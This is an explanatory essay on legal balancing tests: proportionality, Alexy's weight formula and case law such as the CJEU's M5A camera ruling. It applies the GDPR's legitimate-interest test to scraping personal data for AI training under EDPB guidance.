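# Balancing tests for AI: weighing the benefits of development against harm to individuals

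## What a balancing test is and which AI decisions it might govern

A balancing test is a legal method for deciding a case by weighing opposing interests on its particular facts. Courts and regulators use it when two interests both deserve protection and neither takes priority in general, as when a newspaper wants to publish what a politician wants to keep private. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, contains such a test. Companies that train AI models on people's data without asking them mostly rely on this test.

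A balancing test is easiest to understand when compared with three alternatives: a fixed rule, a risk threshold and a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose the owners of a block of flats want cameras in the hallway. A fixed rule might ban cameras in shared hallways, or allow them wherever a majority of owners votes for them. Whoever applies the rule needs to know only whether the facts fall under it. A risk threshold is a level of risk, fixed in advance, above which the law forbids an activity whatever its benefits. If the threshold were a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of leaked footage, someone would have to estimate that chance, but nobody would ask how many burglaries the cameras prevent. A cost-benefit calculation includes those burglaries by estimating the value of the thefts averted in euros. It then subtracts the cost of the equipment and the sum that residents would want in return for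 living under a camera, and the decision goes to the option with the largest net figure.

A balancing test also looks at both sides, but it needs no common unit. The judge asks how serious the intrusion is and how much the purpose matters, then explains in words why one outweighs the other. This lets the judge consider things that nobody has priced well and reach an unusual result in an unusual case. It also makes decisions less predictable, because two careful judges can weigh the same facts differently, and there may be no calculation to check for an error.

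### The cameras in building M5A

The cameras come from a real case, *TK v Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (C-708/18), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided in 2019. In April 2016 the owners' association of a Romanian apartment building voted to install three cameras, one facing the front of the building, one in the ground-floor hallway and one in the lift. TK, who owned a flat there, objected that the cameras infringed his right to a private life and asked a Bucharest court to order their removal. That court asked the CJEU how to interpret the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, which contained the same test.

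The association's interest was in protecting the owners' property, health and life. The CJEU required this interest to be present at the time of the filming and not hypothetical, though owners can act before a first burglary. In this case the danger was not hypothetical, because vandals had damaged the lift many times and there had been thefts and burglaries in several flats.

The association could film only if no less intrusive means would reasonably work as well. It had already tried an intercom with magnetic entry cards, and the thefts had continued. That counted in its favour, as did limiting the cameras to the shared areas and the approach to the building. The CJEU still wanted it to consider less intrusive ways to use the cameras, such as filming only at night or obscuring the parts of the picture where surveillance was unnecessary.

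This had to be weighed against the intrusion on the people being filmed. According to the CJEU, the weight of that intrusion depends on how sensitive the images are, how many people can see them and how, and whether residents could reasonably expect such use. The intrusion counts for more when the information comes from a private setting than when anyone could already look it up.

The CJEU held that EU law does not rule out such cameras, even without the residents' consent, if the conditions are met, and it left the weighing to the Bucharest court. It also repeated an earlier holding that a member state may not fix the result of the balancing for a whole category of personal data without leaving room for a different result in an individual case.

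The balancing test suited the building fairly well. Most of the people affected lived there, and the owners who put up with the filming also got the security. A mistake would also have been easy to undo. The association produced a memorandum recording that the system's hard drive had been erased, although TK told the court that the cameras were still in place. AI training suits the test less well, because the people affected are less likely to share in the benefits and mistakes are harder to undo.

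### Personal data and the six legal bases

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whom the law calls the data subject. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, stress that this definition is wide enough to include public and harmless facts, internet addresses and tracking cookies. Practically anything an organisation does with such data, from collecting to erasing it, counts as processing. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used.

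American law generally permits data collection unless some statute forbids it. The European starting point is the opposite, and a controller needs one of six legal bases before it begins:

- The data subject consents.
- The controller needs the data to perform a contract with the data subject, as a pizzeria needs an address in order to deliver.
- A law requires the processing, as tax law requires companies to keep certain records.
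- Someone's life is at stake, as when a hospital has to ask the family doctor of an unconscious patient about medication.
- The processing serves a public task, such as collecting taxes.
- The controller or a third party has a legitimate interest, the data are necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the data subject do not override it.

The last of these is the legitimate-interest test in Article 6(1)(f), which ends with the balancing test itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national data protection authorities, ranks no basis above another. Under its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024; final version 10 November 2026), legitimate interest is neither a last resort nor a default for controllers who find the other bases too strict.

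Most of the list is of little use to a developer that gathers text from the open web. The developer has no contract with the people who wrote the text, and usually no law requires it to collect what they wrote. Consent is also impractical. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so failing to object does not count. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (consultation version, July 2026) observe that a company that copies web pages has no direct relationship with the people on them. It most probably cannot identify them all, let alone ask each of them beforehand. Putting something online does not amount to consent either, even on a site without a robots.txt file, which site operators usually use to ask automated visitors to keep out. Consent must also be revocable, and a developer cannot easily remove one person's data from a finished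 model.

The remaining legal basis is legitimate interest, which France's data protection authority, the CNIL, expects to be the most common one for AI development. In *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), the CNIL cites the difficulty of obtaining consent at a large scale. According to Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France*, some national regulators would permit scraping for AI training only with prior consent. The CNIL rejects this requirement because it would make training data far too hard, if not impossible, to get.

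This is a practical argument, but the people a company cannot ask might have refused. The weighing therefore has to provide whatever protection their consent would have given them.

EU governments want to add an article to the GDPR that would explicitly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop and operate AI. The article is in the governments' negotiating position of 21 October 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). It is not yet law, and the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its own position until February 2027.

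### Training, development and deployment

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values are set by training. To train a language model, a program takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The weights come to reflect the rules of grammar and facts such as the capital of Peru because this improves the predictions, not because anyone typed them in.

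Much of the text comes from web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. In its broadest form, a program copies the pages on a list of addresses and follows their links to further pages, so a short list can lead to a large part of the internet. These pages include news reports, forum discussions, social media posts and personal blogs, which contain the names, opinions and illnesses of real people. The EDPB warns that a developer who scrapes this broadly may have only limited knowledge of what personal data it has collected. Developers can filter out personal data before training, but filters miss some of it.

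In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB explains that personal data may stay "absorbed" in a model's weights after training. People can sometimes recover that data, through a deliberate attack or by accident in ordinary use, even though the weights hold no list of sentences that an engineer could look through and delete. Authorities therefore have to examine case by case whether a particular model still contains personal data.

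The board divides a model's life into two phases. Development covers everything before the model goes into use, including writing the code, collecting and preparing the data, and training. Deployment covers everything to do with the model's use. Each phase requires its own decision. Before training, a company must decide whether it may use these people's data. Before release, the company or an authority must decide whether anyone may use the model and on what conditions. This second kind of decision is called a deployment approval.

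The GDPR governs the decision to train a model on personal data but only partly governs the decision to release one. A company that processes personal data while running a model needs a legal basis, and the EDPB applies the same three steps there. If the company can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that stage. None of the three steps is a direct test of whether a model is safe to release, so someone would have to adapt the balancing test for it to govern that decision too.

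### Who bears the harm

How far an adapted test could reach depends a good deal on who gets hurt.

Some harm from AI falls on an identifiable person. A chatbot may repeat a private address from its training data, or an image generator may produce fake pornography of a woman whose photographs were in the dataset. The CNIL also gives the example of a generated news article that defames a real person, even though the training data contained nothing about them. In each of these cases, as in TK's complaint, a court can name the victim, describe the interest at stake and ask what that person could have expected.

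Other harms affect many people slightly. Scraping reduces millions of people's control over what they once wrote, though most of them will never notice. The EDPB also describes a chilling effect, in which people who feel that someone is collecting everything they post may begin to censor themselves. One person's slightly greater caution weighs very little against a company's interest in building a useful product, so a test that looks at one complainant at a time would miss how the caution of ten million people could change what a society is willing to discuss. The board tries to prevent this by treating the number of data subjects and the volume of data as part of the severity of the impact, but whoever applies the test must still judge how much weight each additional million people should add.

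AI can also harm everyone at once, including people whose data no developer ever handled. The CNIL tells developers to consider risks to "the proper functioning of society as a whole", including disinformation that undermines democracy. Catastrophic risk is the most extreme case, meaning possible harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. For example, a model might give a small group the means to start a pandemic. A developer could train such a model on scientific text stripped of all personal data. The GDPR would then not apply to the training, even though the danger would be the same.

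The balancing test was built for disputes like TK's, but there is a case for trying to apply it to harm that millions of people share thinly, or that falls on everyone. The CNIL already lets a developer count benefits to the public at large, such as better healthcare, so it would be odd to leave out harms to the public. The EDPB also invites authorities to check whether a developer has guarded against misuse for fraud, deepfakes and disinformation, whose victims may not appear in any training dataset.

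The weighing in the building M5A case relied on a complainant who could come forward, an intrusion whose size a judge could roughly grasp, and a court that could still order the cameras taken down afterwards. These conditions may not hold for AI. When harm is spread thinly, often nobody complains. After a catastrophe, it may be too late to correct the result, so the balance would have to be right before release, and it would rest on estimates that nobody has been able to check against experience.

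## Proportionality: four questions and a formula for weight

Before weighing the cameras against TK's privacy, the Bucharest court had to check that the owners were protecting a real interest and that nothing less intrusive would work. Constitutional courts ask much the same questions, in a fixed order, about laws that restrict rights. Lawyers call this sequence proportionality. It began in nineteenth-century German law and spread after the Second World War to the rest of Europe, Israel, Canada and South Africa (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, 2016). It ends in a balancing test, and scholars still disagree about whether anyone can carry out that step rationally.

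### What each question can rule out

A German dispute over cigarette packets shows how the sequence works. The state obliged tobacco producers to print health warnings on their products. Opponents of the rule complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that it interfered with the producers' freedom to pursue their profession. Afonso da Silva (2023), who retraces the court's steps in *Balancing may be everywhere, but the proportionality test is not*, finds that supporters and critics of proportionality largely agree on what a court has to ask:

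- Legitimate aim: is the state pursuing a goal that it may pursue at all? Protecting smokers' health is such a goal. Keeping a religious minority out of the tobacco trade is not, and a law with that purpose fails here however well it works.
- Suitability: does the measure help to achieve the goal? This rules out useless measures, such as a warning in print too small to read.
- Necessity: would a milder measure achieve as much? This rules out needless harm. If a poster in the shop would deter as many smokers, the state has to leave the packets alone.
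- Balance in the narrow sense: is the gain worth the harm to the right? This can rule out a measure that works and has no milder substitute. Nightly inspections of people's homes might protect children from smoke better than anything gentler, and a court could still find them intolerable.

A measure has to pass all four. The German court found the warnings suitable and necessary for protecting actual and potential smokers, and then held that the burden on the producers was reasonable.

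Suitability and necessity are matters of fact and efficiency, so a judge can settle them without deciding whether health matters more than commercial freedom. If the poster works as well as the printed warning, switching to it helps the producers without harming public health, so even people who rank the two values in opposite ways should agree to switch. Legitimate aim does involve a value judgment, which is why Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues class it with balance, but the judge only has to decide whether a single goal is permissible. The final balance is the only step where someone has to decide how much freedom a given gain in health is worth.

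In practice, the line between necessity and balancing is less clear, because real alternatives tend to be both somewhat milder and somewhat less effective. If a judge accepts only alternatives that work exactly as well, nearly every measure counts as necessary. A judge who accepts a slightly less effective one is already trading some health for some freedom, which is balancing. The European Court of Human Rights takes a middle position, holding that "necessary" does not mean "indispensable" but is not as flexible as "useful" or "reasonable" either (quoted in Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2015, *Personal Data Processing for Behavioural Targeting*). That standard leaves much room for disagreement, including in disputes over training data.

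The GDPR's legitimate-interest test has nearly the same structure. It starts with the controller's interest instead of the state's aim, then tests necessity and balance. Suitability needs no separate step because data that do not help cannot be necessary. Afonso da Silva would still call this only balancing, because he reserves the name "proportionality" for courts' review of state acts, usually statutes. The distinction has some merit, since a legislature that restricts a right has to defend its aim in public and can lose an election over it, whereas a company chooses its own aim.

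### The essence of a right

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a law that restricts a Charter right to be proportionate and also to respect the "essence" of that right. If the law destroys the essence, no benefit can justify it, so a court has no reason to weigh the law's benefits against its harms.

Two CJEU judgments suggest when a measure compromises the essence of a right. *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) concerned a directive that made telecoms companies store records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. The CJEU found the essence of the right to private life intact because the companies did not store what people said, but it struck the directive down as disproportionate. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that legislation giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of that right.

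A weakness of the Charter is that it does not define the essence of any right. A judge who identifies that essence by asking how severe the interference is has gone back to weighing, which the protection of a right's essence is meant to prevent. A written requirement of proportionality also does not guarantee that lawmakers will meet it. De Londras and Tregidga argue in *Rights, Proportionality and Process in EU Counter-Terrorism Law-Making* that the EU continues to pass disproportionate counter-terrorism laws despite procedures meant to make them proportionate.

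### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy wanted to show that the final balance has a structure that others can inspect, much as a logical deduction does. His starting point is a simple rule: the more a measure harms one right, the more important the competing right or public good must be. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, turns this into a formula, which reads as follows if A stands for what he calls abstract weight:

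W = (I1 × A1 × R1) / (I2 × A2 × R2)

The number 1 marks the right that the measure restricts, and 2 marks whatever the measure protects. W is the weight of the restricted right in the particular case, relative to what the measure protects.

I is the intensity of the harm, which is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. This means the harm the measure does to the restricted right and, for the competing side, the harm that would follow if the state dropped the measure. Both numbers therefore describe losses, one actual and one hypothetical, which are easier to compare than a loss and a gain.

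A is a right's abstract weight, the weight it has before anyone looks at the case. In Alexy's example, the right to life has a higher A than the general freedom to do as one likes. He allows A the same three values, but many constitutional rights have equal abstract weight, and then the two A's cancel out.

R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. It is 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

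If W is above 1, the restricted right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If W is below 1, the measure stands. If W is exactly 1, the balancing ends in a stalemate and the legislature may choose.

In the tobacco case, printing a warning was a light interference with the producers' freedom, so I1 is 1. The health risks of smoking are serious, so I2 is 4. If the abstract weights are equal and the evidence on both sides is reliable, W = (1 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × 1) = 1/4. The warnings are clearly proportionate, and the court called the result "obvious". Alexy counts a total ban on tobacco products as a serious interference. That would raise I1 to 4 and W to 1, and the judges would have to leave the matter to parliament.

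The scale also has to work for things that can't be counted. A German satirical magazine, *Titanic*, called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression, which scores 4. It considered "born Murderer" a moderate injury at most, because the magazine had given other people similar joke titles (it called the federal president a "born Citizen"). That makes W at least 4/2 = 2, so this insult could not justify damages. The court judged "cripple" to be humiliating and a serious injury, which makes W 4/4 = 1, and it let the award stand for that insult.

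Evidence becomes decisive in Alexy's other main example, the German ban on cannabis. The court upheld the ban although it considered the legislature's factual assumptions uncertain and no more than "maintainable", which corresponds to an R2 of 1/2. Alexy takes the harm to public health without a ban to be serious at most, so I2 is 4. The interference with liberty is certain, because the ban itself causes it, so R1 is 1. If that interference is moderate, with an I1 of 2, the result depends on how good the evidence for the ban is:

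| Evidence that the ban is needed | R2 | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1 | 2 / (4 × 1) = 1/2 | The ban stands |
| Plausible | 1/2 | 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1 | Stalemate, so the legislature may keep the ban |
| Not evidently false | 1/4 | 2 / (4 × 1/4) = 2 | Liberty prevails and the ban falls |

The middle row is Alexy's reading of the actual case. The bottom row has the same stakes as the top row, but the weaker evidence alone reverses the outcome. The burden of a restriction is usually certain, while the harm it averts is a prediction, so doubt tends to count against restriction. This becomes a serious problem when the predicted harm is human extinction.

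### Whether the values share a scale

Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, doubts that judges can do any of this. In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), he calls the method a "misguided quest for precision and objectivity". People now associate his critique with *Otto-Preminger-Institut v Austria*. Austrian courts had seized a film that mocked Christian beliefs after the Catholic Church complained. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Austrian courts had properly balanced artistic freedom against respect for religious belief. Tsakyrakis replies that religious feeling and free expression "can never be put on the scale".

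He argues that one thing can outweigh another only if both have some amount of the same property, as two parcels both have mass. He thinks free expression and religious feeling share no such property, so weighing cannot have produced the judge's verdict. On his account, the verdict came from something else, perhaps a moral view about mockery, and the talk of weight hides that view so that nobody can challenge it.

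Two other legal philosophers, Grégoire Webber and Francisco Urbina, make related arguments. Urbina argues that if balancing in a proportionality test means maximising some quantity, there is no single quantity to maximise. If it only means reasoning carefully about what is right, he says, it gives judges none of the guidance that people expect from law.

Alexy rejects the premise that the two sides have nothing in common. He argues that a judge compares how much each side matters under the constitution, rather than comparing a film directly with a feeling. This requires only a shared point of view and a rough scale. Judges who argue about what the constitution requires already share a point of view, because without one they could not tell each other they were wrong.

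This reply proves less than Alexy needs, because two judges can argue about the same question even if the constitution contains no answer to it. But the objection also goes too far, because we can see without a common unit that printing a warning is a small burden compared with lung cancer. Rough ranks are enough whenever one harm is slight and the other grave, but not when both are grave. The formula then gives a stalemate unless the evidence or the abstract weights differ, so even on Alexy's account, weighing may settle the easier cases but not the hardest ones.

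### Whether balancing turns rights into interests

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries that balancing weakens rights. A right is valuable to its holder because it holds even when other people would gain by violating it. But a judge who balances treats the right as one good among several, which people can have in larger or smaller amounts. Any such good can be outweighed, so the right fails its holder when others have the most to gain from violating it.

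Alexy accepts that rights come in degrees but denies that this makes them weak, because he thinks their resistance grows faster than the interference does. To show this, he divides each of his three grades into three again, which gives nine steps whose values double from 1 to 256. He imagines a life sentence for throwing a cigar stub into the street. The interference with freedom is on the highest step and the reason for it is on the lowest, so freedom outweighs the reason by 256 to 1. If the steps ran from 1 to 9 and the judge subtracted one side from the other, the gap would be only 8. His real-life example is the word "cripple". Public humiliation of that kind attacks a person's dignity, and he thinks hardly any reason could justify it.

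But the doubling applies to both sides, so a public interest can also reach 256. W is then 1, which leaves the legislature free to authorise the violation. Giving dignity a higher abstract weight helps only until human lives are at stake on the other side. If some acts are to stay forbidden whatever the benefit, that protection has to come from outside the formula, as it does with the essence of a right.

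### Whether the numbers add anything

Habermas also argues that there are no rational standards for weighing, so judges do it "arbitrarily or unreflectively", following habit. Applied to the formula, the complaint is that the result depends entirely on the numbers a judge puts in. The formula includes no rule for choosing between a 2 and a 4, so the result can be no better founded than the judge's hunches. In a later essay, *Total Freedom*, Tsakyrakis suggests that judges like the method anyway because it soothes their anxiety about whether they have the authority to make such decisions.

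Alexy grants most of this. He says the real premises are judgments, which the numbers only illustrate. He also denies that anyone could measure interference on a continuous scale. Nine steps are about the limit, because nobody can understand or defend a classification such as "seriously slightly moderate".

He replies that ordinary legal deduction has the same limitation. A court may reason that treacherous killing is murder, that killing a sleeping person is treacherous, and that a defendant who killed a sleeping person is therefore a murderer. Logic does not justify these premises, but setting out the argument shows which ones need defending. Similarly, a judge who uses the formula has to take a position on how serious each harm is and how good the evidence is, and give reasons for each.

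This defence works for the formula as a checklist. The arithmetic is harder to defend, because it can change the outcome. In the cannabis case, a moderate interference, a serious harm and plausible evidence gave a tie. On the nine-step scale, a mid-range moderate interference is 16 and a mid-range serious harm is 128. With the evidence still at 1/2, W becomes 16 / (128 × 1/2) = 1/4, so the tie becomes a clear win for the ban even though no judgment about cannabis has changed. Alexy could stretch the evidence scale to compensate, but he would then be choosing numbers to suit the answer.

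Alexy also reasons backwards in part of the cannabis example. The court did not say how serious the interference with liberty was. He infers that it was moderate at most, because the court upheld the ban, which would otherwise have been unconstitutional. This is a reasonable way to uncover what the judges must have assumed, but it cannot show whether they were right.

### How lawyers judge proportionality

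Researchers can examine by experiment whether people apply the test consistently. In June and July 2013, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon gave 331 Israeli legal experts a description of a planned military strike on suspected terrorists in Gaza. Half were law graduates studying for a master's degree, and the rest worked in the public and private sectors. The subject was familiar to them because Israel's Supreme Court had applied proportionality to such killings in 2006.

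Each participant read one of sixteen versions of the plan, chosen at random. The versions combined four goals with four levels of danger to people's rights. The goal was to punish, to prevent an attack, to prevent a severe attack, or to strike senior operatives to prevent a severe attack. At the most dangerous level, the target was a car in a built-up area, and the plan did not mention whether soldiers could arrest the suspects instead. The second level added that arrest was impossible, the third also moved the car out of town, and the fourth replaced the car with a motorcycle, which leaves less room for an uninvolved passenger. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about worthy goal, suitability, necessity and balance, then rated the plan's overall proportionality from 1 to 6.

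Some facts did influence the lawyers. Approval rose by 20 percentage points when the goal was prevention instead of punishment, and by almost 24 points when the car was outside the town. But neither the severity of the expected attack nor the seniority of the targets made a measurable difference. The researchers caution that the wording or the sample size may explain this. If the result holds up, it is awkward for a method meant to weigh amounts, because these lawyers responded to the kind of goal and hardly at all to how much harm the strike would prevent.

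Judgments varied more with participants' politics than with any single fact. Participants placed themselves on a scale from hawk to dove, the main divide between right and left in Israel. The probability of judging a plan proportionate was about 91% among hawks, 78% in the centre and 52% among doves. This is a correlation, since nobody can assign political views at random, and Israelis have unusually strong opinions on the subject. The researchers found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to the facts. Both groups adjusted their judgments about equally, from different starting points.

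Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues take the similar adjustments as a hint that incommensurability is less of a problem in practice than in theory. They call the political preferences legally irrelevant, but that is open to dispute for the final balance. There, lawyers must weigh a bystander's safety against a military gain, and the law assigns no weight to either. Lawyers have to get the weights elsewhere, and their politics is an obvious source.

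Answering the four questions one by one did not make participants' judgments more responsive to the facts or reduce the influence of politics. When a plan had to pass all four questions, the approval rate was at least 24 points lower than the 76% who approved on balance alone, as one would expect with more chances to fail. But in the overall rating, which participants gave last, 80% approved, close to the figure for balance alone. Many seem to have gone through the separate questions and then relied on their general sense of the trade-off.

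In *Necessity or balancing*, Steiner, Netzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) found that people who judged a policy by asking whether less restrictive means existed gave rights more protection than people who weighed the policy's benefit against its harm. This may be because looking for an alternative lets people protect the right without giving up the goal, whereas weighing makes them choose between the two.

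Professional judges may do better than lawyers in general. Van Aaken and Sarel (2022), in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, gave administrative judges, law students and students of other subjects the same kinds of cases in different wording. The wording barely affected the judges' proportionality decisions, though the judges were still open to other biases in decisions unrelated to proportionality.

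Judges who are not swayed by clever wording may still disagree with one another. The philosopher Daniel Statman asked academic experts, military experts and lay people how many civilian casualties would be proportionate in war. According to I-CONnect's conference report *Proportionality in Public Policy*, the experts agreed with one another no more than the lay people did, which casts doubt on whether anyone has expertise in this question.

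## The legitimate-interest test applied to training data

A company that wants to train a model on scraped text must first judge for itself whether it may. Before it starts, it has to write down what its interest is, why it needs the data and why using the data does not harm the people concerned too much. A data protection authority may examine this assessment later, though it is unsettled how far the authority can substitute its own view. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, reports that under the EDPB's final guidelines, authorities should not unduly replace the judgment of a controller that has acted reasonably.

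Three EDPB documents explain how to do the assessment: the opinion on AI models, the final guidelines on legitimate interest and the draft guidelines on web scraping. The draft guidelines cover training data in the most detail, but the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026 and could still change them.

### Stating the interest

An interest is the benefit a controller hopes to gain, and a purpose is what it does with the data to gain that benefit. A shop has an interest in selling more shoes, and it processes customers' addresses for the purpose of advertising. An AI developer may have an interest in offering an assistant, and its purpose is then to train the assistant's underlying model.

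The EDPB accepts an interest as legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real and present instead of speculative. Its examples are developing a conversational agent to assist users, developing a system to detect fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that passed its members' data to sponsors for payment (C-621/22), the CJEU accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is not contrary to the law.

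Some interests fail the test at the first step, legitimacy, before necessity or balance is considered. A developer cannot have a legitimate interest in building a manipulative system that the EU's AI Act prohibits. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes a Lithuanian case about shadow blocking, in which a platform deliberately hides from users that it is restricting them. The court found the practice contrary to the GDPR's principle of lawfulness, so a company that processed data for this purpose would now fail at the first step.

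Stating the interest precisely is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know yet what people will use it for. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), the draft scraping guidelines recommend that such a developer name its broader objective, for example commercial development or scientific research. The governments' proposed Article 88bis would go further and write AI development into the GDPR as a possible legitimate interest. But if the interest is simply "commercial AI development", nobody can tell how much it would suffer without one particular website, which makes both necessity and the balance hard to assess.

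*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) arose after Germany's competition authority forbade Meta to combine people's Facebook data, without their consent, with data about what they did elsewhere online. One of Meta's justifications was that it used the data to improve its product. In 2023 the CJEU did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but found it "doubtful" that this interest could override users' rights, especially where the user was a child. It cited the scale of the processing, its significant impact on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it.

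The CJEU accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh the rights of Meta's users. A developer that scrapes text "to improve our model" should expect the same doubts at the balancing stage. Those doubts apply less strongly if the developer scrapes only an occasional comment from each person, because Meta tracked the same people across many websites and could learn far more about each of them.

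### How good an alternative has to be

Whether training passes the necessity step depends on how well a less intrusive alternative has to work. In its final guidelines, the EDPB asks whether the controller could reasonably achieve its interest "just as effectively" by a less intrusive method. The CJEU used the same words in *Meta*.

Miguel Poiares Maduro, an advocate general who advised the CJEU before it decided *Huber* (C-524/06), proposed a stricter test for controllers. Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, objected to a central register in which the German authorities kept data on foreign residents but not on German citizens. Maduro argued that the register was unlawful if the authorities could enforce the residence rules another way, such as with local registers. The alternative could be slower and less convenient as long as it could "perform adequately".

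The CJEU's 2008 judgment in *Huber* did not go as far. It allowed a central register if the register held only the necessary data and centralising them made the residence rules more effective. The case was also about a public authority's task, not a company's legitimate interest, although the law uses the word "necessary" for both.

The choice between these readings matters for synthetic data, meaning text that a program generates to resemble real text without describing real people. Suppose a developer builds two versions of a customer-service chatbot. The one trained on real conversations answers 92% of test questions correctly, and the one trained on synthetic conversations answers 88%. If an alternative must be "just as effective", the synthetic data do not qualify and the real conversations count as necessary. On Maduro's reading, the test is whether 88% is adequate for customer service.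 If it is, the developer cannot use the real conversations.

Anonymised text is a slightly stronger alternative on the EDPB's reading. Replacing names and email addresses with invented ones makes very little difference to a language model, which can learn how sentences work from either, and the EDPB considers this measure particularly suitable for such models. Full anonymisation means removing more than names, since a post about a rare disease in a small town can identify its writer without one. Removing every such detail may also remove what made the post useful. A developer could then reject anonymised text as less effective, while Maduro would ask whether the remaining text was good enough.

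Using synthetic text or anonymising scraped posts does not avoid personal data altogether. The programs that generate synthetic text are usually trained on real text, and a developer must collect posts before anonymising them.

The "just as effectively" reading lets a developer reject an alternative because of any loss of quality measured in its own tests. Under the "adequately" reading, what counts as adequate depends on how the developer states its interest. If the interest is to build the most capable assistant possible, no alternative that produces a less capable one is adequate. The EDPB's opinion is not entirely consistent on which reading applies. It first uses the phrase "just as effectively", but in the next sentence the EDPB treats personal data as unnecessary whenever the purpose is "also possible" with a model that involves none, which is closer to Maduro's reading.

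Since the CJEU and the EDPB's final guidelines both use the stricter wording for alternatives, the necessity test will probably shrink training sets more often than it forbids training. The EDPB tells authorities to look closely at the amount of personal data. PPC Land reports that under the draft scraping guidelines, it may be crucial for a developer to narrow its criteria so that it does not collect "a wide part of the internet". Developers can meet this demand because they can test whether a model gets noticeably worse without a given group of websites.

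Asking for consent is another alternative to consider when a company already has contact with the data subjects. In the tennis case, the CJEU pointed out that the association could have told its members about the plan and asked for their consent. Tsakiliotis, in *Die Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten zum Training von KI-Systemen aufgrund „berechtigter Interessen“*, concludes that consent is then a milder and equally effective means, so a platform that can easily ask its users has to do so. Platforms would dispute "equally effective", since many users would refuse or never answer. His argument also has the odd result that a platform would need its users' permission to train on their posts, while an outside company that scraped the same posts would not, because it has no way to ask.

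### What the data subjects stand to lose and gain

After the necessity step, the developer has to describe how training could affect the people in the data. The effects depend partly on what the data reveal. The EDPB considers that using financial and location data can seriously affect people, even though the GDPR's special ban on sensitive data does not cover them. Data about children also call for particular caution.

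In assessing the impact on individuals, the EDPB looks at the volume of data per person as well as the number of people and the total volume. A million restaurant reviews by a million customers involve many people but reveal little about each one. Twenty years of one person's blog might be enough to reconstruct that person's life, even though it would add almost nothing to the total. Combining datasets increases the impact further, because an anonymous remark in one may match a name in another.

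The EDPB then considers the possible consequences of the processing and how severe and likely they are. A model might help an employer discriminate against an applicant, or it might repeat a false accusation about a named person. The likelihood depends partly on the developer's safeguards against misuse.

PPC Land describes two examples from the draft scraping guidelines of how these factors work together. In the first, an organisation collects publicly available voice recordings to build a tool that generates voices. It takes no extra measures to protect the recordings or limit unlawful reuse, and the EDPB concludes that it cannot rely on legitimate interest. In the second, an organisation builds a text system from freely accessible sources that people clearly made public themselves. It excludes copyrighted material, guards against memorisation and publishes its sources, and it will generally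 pass the test. The examples differ in too many ways to show which fact decides the result. However, someone can use a cloned voice to impersonate its owner, so the first organisation probably needed stronger safeguards than the second.

Benefits to the data subjects can weigh in the developer's favour. The EDPB mentions better access to healthcare and education, and financial gains for people who use a model in their work. But it tells authorities to distinguish the people in the training data from the people who later use the model, because the two groups face different risks. Their benefits also differ. Someone who wrote gardening posts in 2011 may never use the chatbot trained on them. If the chatbot helps other gardeners, that supports the developer's interest but does not make up for any harm to the writer.

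Wery reports that the final guidelines give better recognition to commercial interests but do not give all legitimate interests equal weight. A developer's interest in detecting fraud, which protects many people from loss, would presumably count for more than an interest in making a popular chatbot slightly more fluent.

### What people could reasonably expect

Under the GDPR's preamble, the balance depends partly on whether data subjects could reasonably expect this kind of processing when and where their data were collected. If they could not, their interests may override the controller's. The EDPB considers whether people published the data themselves, whether they know the data are online, whether they have any relationship with the company, what kind of website the data came from and what privacy settings it offered.

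Meeting the GDPR's information duties, such as with a notice in a privacy policy, does not by itself prove that anyone expected the training, though leaving people uninformed can count against a company. A website's actual practices carry more weight. PPC Land reports two examples from the draft scraping guidelines. Users can reasonably expect scraping for AI on an open platform that tells them others might scrape their posts and does not prohibit it. It is not reasonable to expect this of users whose platform blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests and expressly rules out AI development, even if a scraper gets in anyway.

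The criterion is hard to apply to most of the web, which falls between these examples. For a forum post from 2009, "collection" could mean the day the forum received it or the day a scraper copied it. Hardly anyone in 2009 foresaw language models, but in 2026 many people know that companies train on web pages. If the later date counts, the relevant expectation arose largely because companies were already training on them.

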